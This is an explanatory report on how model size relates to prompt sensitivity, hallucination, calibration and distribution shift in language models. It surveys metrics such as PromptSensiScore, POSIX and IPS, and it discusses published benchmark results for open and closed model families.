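# Robustness, prompt sensitivity and hallucination in small and large language models

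## What do small, robust, calibrated and hallucination mean?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants and many search tools. The largest models run only in data centres, while the smallest fit on a laptop or a phone and cost very little to run, so many companies would like to use small models wherever they can. The usual objection is that small models are less reliable. People who work with them complain that a change of wording disrupts their answers, that they fail on unfamiliar tasks, that they misjudge their own answers and that they make up facts. Researchers use several of the key words for these problems in more than one sense, so the words need defining before the complaints can be checked.

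### Parameters, and what counts as small

A model's size normally means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and that turn input text into a prediction. An "8B" model has about eight billion parameters. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into sub-networks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

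OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models of this kind. Each expert layer has 128 experts in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. For each token, a router scores all the experts in the layer, and only the four with the highest scores run. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. As a result, only 5.1 billion of the larger model's 116.8 billion parameters are active for each token, and only 3.6 billion of the smaller model's 20.9 billion.

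The active parameter count mostly determines how much computation each token takes, and the total count determines how much memory the model needs. OpenAI compressed most of the parameters to about four bits each, so the smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. The difference in size between the two models depends on which count is used. The larger has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller, but only 1.4 times as many active ones.

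There is no agreed threshold for "small" either. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) found that some researchers set the limit at one billion parameters and others at ten billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant roughly anything under 10 billion parameters, but the limit changes as hardware improves. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) cites a relative rule, under which a small model is 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of the day. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) uses no threshold and calls a model small only in comparison with another model.

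Here, a small model is an open model with up to about 40 billion parameters in total, or the cheapest tier of a closed family such as GPT-5. We use price as a proxy for size in closed models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Product names are not a useful guide to size. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announces a "Small" model with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, that needs at least two to four high-end data-centre chips.

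### Why compare within one family

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and by rewarding some of its outputs over others (reinforcement learning). Post-training largely shapes how the model responds to questions it cannot answer.

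To measure the effect of size, a study should hold both stages fixed and change only the parameter count. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a set of models for this purpose, which share an architecture and were trained on the same text in the same order. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used four of them, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, for that reason. If the largest Pythia model recalls a fact that the smallest does not, a difference in training text cannot explain it.

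*PolyPythias* (2025) notes that even this suite originally had only one training run per size, and that chance affects every run, starting with the random initial values of the parameters. A modest gap between two neighbouring sizes might therefore be luck. *PolyPythias* added runs with ten random seeds per size, but only up to 410 million parameters, because repeating the larger runs costs too much. The Pythia models are also only pretrained, so they cannot show how size interacts with post-training.

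Models in commercial families have post-training, but those in the same family are not necessarily trained the same way. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. The compute per token differs by a factor of only about 1.4, so the smaller model probably also saw much less text.

Comparisons across model families are much worse for isolating the effect of size. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. Small models came both first and last at recognising that the species were unknown. OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model, gpt-5-nano, scored highest at 99.5%, compared with 97.5% for the full GPT-5. Meta's 3-billion-parameter llama-3.2-3b-instruct scored lowest at 8%. The two small models differ in developer,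 training data and post-training, and Meta released its model almost a year earlier. Testing only the Llama model against GPT-5 would have given a large and misleading difference between small and large models.

Reasoning effort confounds comparisons of model size, a problem older studies did not have. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how long it runs. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.1% at high effort, while the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% at low effort, both without tools. The larger model's lead shrinks from 14 points when both use low effort to less than four when both use high effort, so there is no single "size gap" on this test. On MMLU, a broad exam that depends more on knowledge, the smaller model at high effort (85.3%) still fell just short of the larger one at low effort (85.9%).

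The benefit of high reasoning effort also depends on how difficult the problem is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems that require finding the best explanation for a set of facts. High effort raised the model's score on the hardest third from 53.8% to 69.2% but gave no such gain on the easiest third.

### Robustness

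A robust model keeps performing well when its input changes in ways that should not matter or that a competent user would handle easily. This definition covers two different properties.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. For example, a model should give the same answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name Australia's capital city." A model's answers can change even when its score doesn't, since it might get 70% under both wordings of a test but answer different questions correctly each time. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates errors that come from vague or misleading prompts from errors that come from the model itself. A bad answer to a misleading prompt is not evidence of prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the misleading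 prompt has a different meaning.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example, the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" Such a question may be rare in the training text, and some models get it wrong. Distribution shift also occurs when a clinic runs a model tuned on textbook cases on its doctors' hurried notes.

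### Hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for a general audience, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) that other definitions differ mostly in what a statement should be checked against.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, judge hallucination only against what the model had access to. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the training data and an intrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the input. They accept the odd-looking result that a false answer may not be a hallucination and a true answer may be one. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong,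 because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but the answer matches its training data and so is not a hallucination. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and is asked what the document states, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the Games were held there.

This definition is attractive because it needs no outside judge of truth, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same separation. But few developers publish their training data, so outsiders have to guess what is in it. Bang and colleagues, for example, assume that it includes Wikipedia. Learning that the model's sources were out of date also doesn't help a user who has a wrong answer. This report therefore uses "hallucination" more broadly to mean a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

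Errors from memory, where the model has only its parameters to rely on, should be distinguished from errors against a supplied document, where the document contains the right answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests both. Its memory test has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia. They were picked to be hard, and five open models had failed every one. Its document test asks for long answers based only on a supplied text.

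GPT-5 scored 69.6% on documents and 55.8% from memory, while GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% and 16.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and 63.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and 30.7%. In both families, the gap between the two models is much larger from memory than on documents. But the cheaper models' memory scores are not directly comparable, because they declined to answer at very different rates. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions, against 13.3% for GPT-5, so some of its lost points may be facts it could have produced if pushed to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined only 5.1%, so most of its lost points were wrong answers.

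### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Abstention means declining to answer or responding "I don't know". To abstain on the right questions, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. This estimate can come from the probability the model assigns to its answer or a percentage it writes out.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

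Base models tend to be well calibrated because pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the real text. If its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would lower the penalty, so training tends to correct them. Post-training optimises for other objectives and can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

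Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scores' absolute level. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. If another model gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones, it is poorly calibrated, but a user can remove every error by discarding answers scored below 97%.

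### Two ways to count errors

Let *c* be the number of questions that a model answers correctly, *w* the number it answers wrongly and *a* the number on which it abstains. Then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *w* + *a*)
- overall error rate = *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*)
- conditional hallucination rate = *w* / (*w* + *a*)

The overall error rate is the share of all questions that end in a false answer. The conditional hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right and asks how often, on the rest, it gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

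| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Overall error rate | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Model B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 40/80 = 50% |

Model A gives fewer false answers. Model B is more willing to admit ignorance, but it has so much more ignorance to admit that it still gives more false answers. A little algebra connects the measures:

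overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

The first factor reflects how much the model fails to get right, and the second how it behaves in those cases.

The reversal also happens with real models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reports accuracy of 29.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 15.5% for gpt-oss-20b, with overall error rates of 49.1% and 53.2%, so the larger model looks better. Dividing each error rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives conditional rates of about 70% and 63%, which makes the smaller model look better. OpenAI's model card uses "hallucination rate" for the overall rate, while *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, uses it for the conditional rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. Hallucination rates from the two sources therefore can't be compared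 directly.

The conditional rate also has a weakness, because each model is scored only on the questions it failed to get right, and these differ between models. For a model that knows a lot, the remaining questions are mostly obscure, and nobody has shown that obscure questions are as easy as others to recognise as unanswerable.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports similar accuracy for two of its cheap models, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%.

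A scoreboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, and developers who train towards such scoreboards have a reason to prefer guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) demonstrates the effect with GPT-5, which answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers seemed inconsistent. Accuracy dropped from 49% to 42%, which is worse by the usual measure, but the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%.

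### Storage, behaviour or measurement

GPT-5 mini's 16.0% on the FACTS memory test could have several causes. The model may have too few parameters to store the missing facts, in which case only a bigger model or a search tool will supply them. It may also store facts that it leaves out of its answers because OpenAI trained it to be cautious, in which case different post-training would change the result. The scoring matters too, because it gives no credit for abstention. GPT-5 mini answered about 16% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 31%, so a test that counted false statements would have ranked GPT-5 mini above GPT-5. Every reported gap between small and large models raises the same question of whether it comes from what the models can store, how their developers trained them to behave, or how the gap was measured.

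## Does the wording of a prompt matter more to small models?

Within a model family, larger models are usually less sensitive to wording than smaller ones. Across families, size is a poor guide, and some models with 7 billion parameters are less sensitive than others with 32 billion. Part of the gap arises because small models get fewer questions right, and a score near 50% can vary more than a score near 95%.

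### What researchers vary and how they measure it

Researchers test prompt sensitivity by changing a prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. They may paraphrase the instruction, add typos or shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question. They may change the template, the fixed text and punctuation around the question, for instance from "Answer:" to "ANSWER::". They may also change the number of worked examples, for instance from none (a zero-shot prompt) to a few (a few-shot prompt).

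*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues that found a gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing the prompt had the largest effect when models wrote free text.

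The simplest measures compare total scores. Suppose a model takes the same test with *n* different prompts and scores A₁ to Aₙ, with an average of Ā. Then:

- performance spread = highest score − lowest score
- standard deviation = √[((A₁ − Ā)² + … + (Aₙ − Ā)²) / n]

The spread depends only on the scores for the best and worst prompts, so it tends to grow as researchers try more prompts. The standard deviation uses the scores for all the prompts. Neither measure reflects changes in individual answers that leave the total score the same.

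PromptSensiScore, which *ProSA* (2024) introduced, avoids this problem by working question by question. Let *Y*(p) be 1 if the model answers the question correctly with prompt p and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is

S = (sum of |Y(p) − Y(q)| over all pairs of prompts p and q) / (number of pairs)

and PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. If a model gets a question right with 11 prompts and wrong with one, 11 pairs disagree and S is 0.17. If it gets the question right with six and wrong with six, 36 pairs disagree and S is 0.55, the highest possible value. But a model that gives a different wrong answer every time gets an S of 0, as if it were perfectly steady.

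Chatterjee and colleagues designed their index, POSIX, to catch that case. It ignores the correct answer and looks at how the probability of each response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. For prompts x₁ to xₙ and the responses y₁ to yₙ that they produce:

ψ = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

Lⱼ is the length of response yⱼ in tokens, and dividing by it stops long responses from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets of prompts. A value of 0 means the wording makes no difference. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means switching prompts typically doubles or halves the probability per token. POSIX also counts changes in probability that leave the response the same. Chatterjee and colleagues included these changes because a response that has become much less likely is closer to changing.

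### Larger models are usually steadier within a family

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on model size. The researchers tested 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families on two multiple-choice tests, ARC (school science) and MMLU. The five prompt templates differed only in details such as capital letters, double colons and "A)" instead of "A.".

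They measured how combinations of words in the question contribute to the answer. Their example is the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. Neither word carries that meaning alone. To isolate the joint effect, they replaced words with a placeholder and recorded *v*, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

I(green, hand) = v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

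Larger combinations follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting. Together the interactions reproduce the model's log-odds exactly, whichever words are hidden. This algebraic identity holds for any function, so it does not show that the network itself uses these combinations.

The sensitivity score, IPS, compares the interactions under two templates. Qin and colleagues rescaled the interactions so that the largest had a size of about 1 and kept those above 0.1. If an interaction has strength *a* under one template and *b* under the other, its instability is

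|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2)

IPS averages this over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. It runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, which is the value for any interaction that switches between supporting and opposing the correct answer. These are the ARC scores for models with instruction or chat training:

| Series | 0.5–1B | 1.5–1.7B | 3–4B | 7–8B | 13–14B | 32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
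| Qwen2 | 1.67 | 1.48 | – | 1.37 | – | – | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.41 | – |
| Llama-2 | – | – | – | 1.69 | 1.54 | – | 1.43 |
| OLMo-2 | 1.74 | – | – | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.62 | – |

Qin and colleagues conclude that sensitivity falls systematically with size. That fits the Qwen and Llama series well, but the OLMo-2 models hardly improve beyond 7 billion parameters. In the older OLMo base models, which Qin and colleagues left out of their size comparison, sensitivity rises from 1.63 at 1 billion parameters to 1.70 at 7 billion. The model series can also matter more than size. Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters scores 1.37, better than both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with 32 billion.

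Post-training affects prompt sensitivity about as much as model size does. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of good answers, lowered the score of Llama-3 8B from 1.66 to 1.47. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the score of Llama-2 base models from 1.72 to 1.51. Every instruction-tuned model in the study was steadier than its base model except OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, whose score rose from 1.71 to 1.72.

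Mixture-of-experts models were less steady than dense ones in most families, and their smaller active size does not seem to explain it. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, yet it was less steady than the dense Qwen3 4B, scoring 1.58 against 1.48 on ARC and 1.62 against 1.55 on MMLU (higher is less steady). The dense Qwen3 32B, which is close in total size, scored 1.41 on ARC. Qin and colleagues suggest that a change of template can send the same words to different experts, though they did not trace the routing to check. Two of their other matched pairs are weaker evidence because they compare models from different generations or with different training. Mixtral 8x7B was no less steady than the dense Mistral 7B, but it also has more active parameters, 13 billion against 7 billion.

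None of these scores is low. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved, so IPS measures many changes that don't affect the answer a user sees. Models with lower IPS do give the same answer across templates more often, but a drop from 1.68 to 1.27 can't be converted into a specific number of answers. Larger models were more stable mainly in interactions between a few words, while interactions that involve most of the question remained almost as unstable as in smaller models.

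### Where the pattern breaks

Older studies found less benefit from size. Chatterjee and colleagues concluded in 2024 that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. They also found that sensitivity varied among models of similar size. Across eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the POSIX score for a mixture of prompt changes on MMLU ranged from 0.44 for Llama-2 7B chat to 1.41 for OLMo 7B Instruct.

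The POSIX results also differ from those of Qin and colleagues on instruction tuning. Tuning on the same mixture lowered the POSIX score of Llama-2 7B from 0.82 to 0.44 but raised that of Mistral 7B from 0.67 to 0.89 and that of OLMo 7B from 1.13 to 1.41. The two measures may be measuring different things. Post-training often makes a model put nearly all its probability on one response. If a new prompt changes that response, the ratio of probabilities is very large, so POSIX rises even if such changes are rare.

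*ProSA* found mixed results in the same year. Llama-3 70B was the least sensitive model, but Qwen1.5 models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. In the Llama-2 chat family, sensitivity seemed to rise with size. Sadrieh cites results from Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B model, although the larger model had the better average score.

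More recent results are also mixed. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or validate them uncritically. They gave the models eight versions of each situation and counted how often pairs of versions led to different verdicts, as PromptSensiScore does. The only 70B model, Llama-3.3, was the steadiest on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

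That study is only indirect evidence on wording, because its prompt versions do not all mean the same thing. Telling the model that the user badly needed reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points, while asking for an independent judgment lowered it by 20 points.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) studies clinical questions in low-resource settings, where a clinic may have only ordinary processors to run a model on. Most earlier healthcare evaluations measured accuracy, reasoning or safety, and did not check whether a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases a clinical question. Because the study covers only small models, it cannot show that large ones are more consistent. But a clinic that can only run a small model mostly needs to know how far to trust that model.

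### How a change of wording reaches the answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the problem with calculus. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let *y* be the next token, such as the letter of the correct option. If the hidden states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

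log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where *g* is the gradient, which records how strongly the log probability responds to each number in h₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the change:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Two prompts must therefore give nearly the same probability if their hidden states are close or if the model barely responds to the difference.

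Liu and Chu found that the limit usually loosens deeper in the network. In Llama-3.2 3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to compensate. They contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier, which pulls images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models fail to group prompts by meaning and so have to learn each wording separately.

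The contrast with ResNet is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but the formula for language models uses raw distances. Hidden states in language models tend to get longer from layer to layer, so some of the growth may come from length alone. Also, a loose upper limit allows a large change but does not cause one.

They therefore tested the idea by replacing the hidden state of one prompt with that of the other partway through the network and letting the later layers run as usual. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC, the log probability of the correct letter originally differed by 2.49 between the two prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Swapping a quarter of the way through the network cut the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. This confirms that the wording affects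 the answer through differences between the hidden states. The larger reductions from later swaps are less surprising, since later swaps leave fewer layers in which the two runs can diverge.

The same analysis helps to show which changes are risky. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden states further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least. A misspelt word often breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the study explains why small models are sensitive but doesn't show that large ones are less so.

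### Why less accurate models vary more

A shift in probabilities changes a multiple-choice answer only if another option overtakes the leading one. A small shift is enough when a model gives 52% to the right option and 48% to a rival, but a much larger one is needed when the split is 95% to 5%. Consistent with this, *ProSA* reported that more confident models were less sensitive to the prompt.

Suppose Model A has a 50% chance of getting each question right and Model B has a 95% chance. A new prompt template shifts the log-odds of a right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), up or down by 0.5.

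| | Usual score | After an unfavourable change | After a favourable change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Model B | 95% | 92% | 97% | 5 points |

The same disturbance moves Model A's score about five times as far as Model B's. Model A's score also varies more if a change of wording affects each question independently. The standard deviation of the score on *n* questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). On a 100-question test, that is 5 points for Model A and 2.2 for Model B.

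On a test where small models score 50% and large ones 95%, the small models will therefore look more sensitive even if wording affects both equally. On a test that is hard for every model, the effect reverses, because a larger model's score may rise from very low towards 50%. The Llama-2 figures may be an example. The 70B model's scores ranged from 9.38% to about 55%, a spread of 45.48 points, so its average was below 55%, and the 7B model's average was lower still. The formula would produce a small rise in standard deviation between such averages, so the rise is poor evidence that the larger model reacts more strongly to wording.

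A model with low accuracy can still be consistent across prompts. For example, it can score 50% by getting the same half of the questions right with every prompt. With many prompts, an average accuracy of *p* only sets an upper limit on PromptSensiScore of about 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 for Model A and 0.095 for Model B.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found a strong link between quality and stability in a single model. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in ten ways. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, they compared the average score of its 11 versions with their standard deviation. The fitted line was

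average score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of 0.70, meaning that differences in one measure account for 70% of the variation in the other. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but nothing in it scales with model size. It shows that the instructions one model handles well are also the ones it handles consistently. Some of that is unavoidable on a scale that stops at 100, since an average close to the top leaves little room for variation.

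They also built a tool that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit directions. On coding tasks, it raised the average score from 77.2 to 83.2 and cut the standard deviation from 13.0 to 7.7. On creative writing, the standard deviation halved but the average fell by 8%. Some of the stability comes from narrowing the request. In their example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for one specific sorting algorithm, which rules out other correct answers.

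The accuracy effect does not fully explain the results of Qin and colleagues. IPS uses log-odds, which have no ceiling at 100%, so near-perfect accuracy does not by itself lower a model's IPS. IPS could still be linked to accuracy, though less strongly, because a model that is very unsure of the answer may have only weak interactions, which would make small disturbances proportionally large. To separate the effects of size and accuracy, researchers could give the small model easier questions until its accuracy matches the large model's, and then vary the wording.

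### Rigid scoring creates part of the problem

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from scoring methods that miss correct answers. One method searches the model's text for an answer in a fixed format. Another, log-likelihood scoring, doesn't let the model write a reply, but compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. Either method can miss a correct answer when a template leads the model to phrase it in an unexpected way.

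Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual methods and also with a second language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

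Rankings also became steadier. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between two templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. A rigid method can work if it accepts different forms of the right answer. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave almost the same stability as the judge.

This is a strong objection to claims based on total scores, but wording can still change individual answers. People marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. For the rest, the outcome depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma-2 9B switched between right and wrong on 48% of the questions. Gains and losses largely cancel in the total, so a benchmark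 score can look stable even when rephrasing a question changes the answer.

The objection also applies when no written answer is marked. Liu and Chu used 12 templates from *ProSA* and tracked the probability that the next token was the correct letter. At least four of those templates end with neither "Answer:" nor an instruction to reply with a letter. After one of them, a model might begin with "The correct answer is", which lowers the probability of the letter without making the answer wrong. Qin and colleagues' templates all end with some form of "Answer:", so this problem affects their results on model size less.

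Hua and colleagues did not test whether rigid scoring explains the gap between small and large models. Their data are insufficient to determine this, because their four open models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the other three are cheaper closed models of unpublished size. Rigid scoring could widen the gap if small models stray from the requested format more often.

In their results on ARC-Challenge, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviation averages 0.78 points for the open models and 0.46 for the closed ones. Accuracy may explain the gap, since the closed models score 94% to 96% and the open ones 83% to 90%. Dividing each standard deviation by √(p(1 − p)), which removes the effect of accuracy in the simple model above, gives about the same value for both groups. This is only one test, and the result depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers,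 its standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2 points.

Rigid scoring therefore accounts for much of the sensitivity in older benchmark results, and differences in accuracy account for some of the remaining gap between models. Neither explains why sensitivity falls as model size increases in the Qwen and Llama-2 series.

### Training a model to ignore wording

Developers can also train a model to respond consistently. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh compared this approach with more elaborate methods on four models from two families, at two sizes.

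The results suggest that searching for one good prompt has limited value. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular combination of phrasing and example, and on some tasks more than 70% did. A phrasing that helps with one question may hurt with another, so one template is rarely the best for every question.

Sadrieh also found that different phrasings can conflict during ordinary training. Training calculates a gradient for each phrasing, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to every parameter. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs. Standard training averages the gradients, which cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

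Sadrieh's first remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction in which most phrasings move each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. The second, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, then resolves conflicts in the same way. When training could change all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

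Plain training on several phrasings raised accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce that variance. Two other methods explicitly penalised inconsistency. One penalised differences between the model's output probabilities for different phrasings, and the other trained the model to give matching prompts similar hidden states. The gains from these two methods did not carry over to data unlike the training data.

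One of the four models was Qwen3 8B, so the work is directly relevant to small models, although that model behaved differently from the others. The improvement needs no extra parameters, so at least part of small models' sensitivity comes from how developers train them. Large models might benefit just as much, which would leave the gap between small and large models unchanged.

A user who cannot retrain a model can instead put a worked example in the prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues found that even one example almost always reduced sensitivity significantly. Qin and colleagues saw a reduction in every model they tested, and for most models the first example helped more than any later one.

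## Do small models fail more when the task differs from what they were trained on?

Small models usually lose more points than large ones when a test changes, but much of that gap is due to their lower scores on the original test. After allowing for those scores, size makes little difference when researchers retell a maths problem as a story or translate an exam. Extra size does help when changes add steps to a problem. It also helps with badly broken-up words, though mostly below about 4 billion parameters. In some model families it helps with irrelevant text and conflicting instructions too, although training seems to matter at least as much there.

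### Raw drops and effective robustness

The simplest measure of a distribution shift is the raw drop, which is the score on the original test minus the score on the shifted one. A raw drop is hard to compare between models that start from different scores. Effective robustness deals with this by comparing each model with others of similar accuracy. Researchers plot many models' scores on both tests, fit a line, and measure how far each model lies above or below it:

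effective robustness = score on the shifted test − score the line predicts from the original test

Suppose the fitted line is: shifted score = 1.2 × original score − 25. Here are two invented models:

| | Original | Shifted | Raw drop | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70 | 60 | 10 | 59 | +1 |
| Large model | 95 | 88 | 7 | 89 | −1 |

The small model loses more points, but it does slightly better than its original score would suggest. The large model does slightly worse.

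Such lines often fit well. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared models' scores on SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with their scores on matching tests built from other text. Models with higher SQuAD scores did better on the new text by a predictable amount. People scored well above the line, so the models' lower scores on the new text can't be due entirely to its questions being harder for everyone. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) plotted effective robustness against parameter count for two early families, GPT-2 and BERT, and found no strong correlation, but the largest of those models had only about 1.5 billion parameters.

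*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the linear relationship between original and shifted scores fails for some kinds of corrupted input, and that better original scores sometimes go with worse shifted ones. Differences in training data can also be mistaken for robustness, because a test that is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to another. The paper controls for accuracy on several original tests at once, and with that control the image model CLIP lost its apparent advantage in robustness.

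Most experiments on recent language models include too few models to fit a line, but comparing odds, the number of right answers per wrong one, is a rough substitute. As with changes of wording, the same change in odds moves a high score less. For example, halving the odds lowers a score of 80% to 67%, but a score of 95% only to 90.5%. If a shift divides two models' odds by the same factor, any difference in how many points they lose is due only to their starting scores. This comparison assumes a particular slope for the line, so small differences between factors mean little.

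### New questions in place of familiar ones

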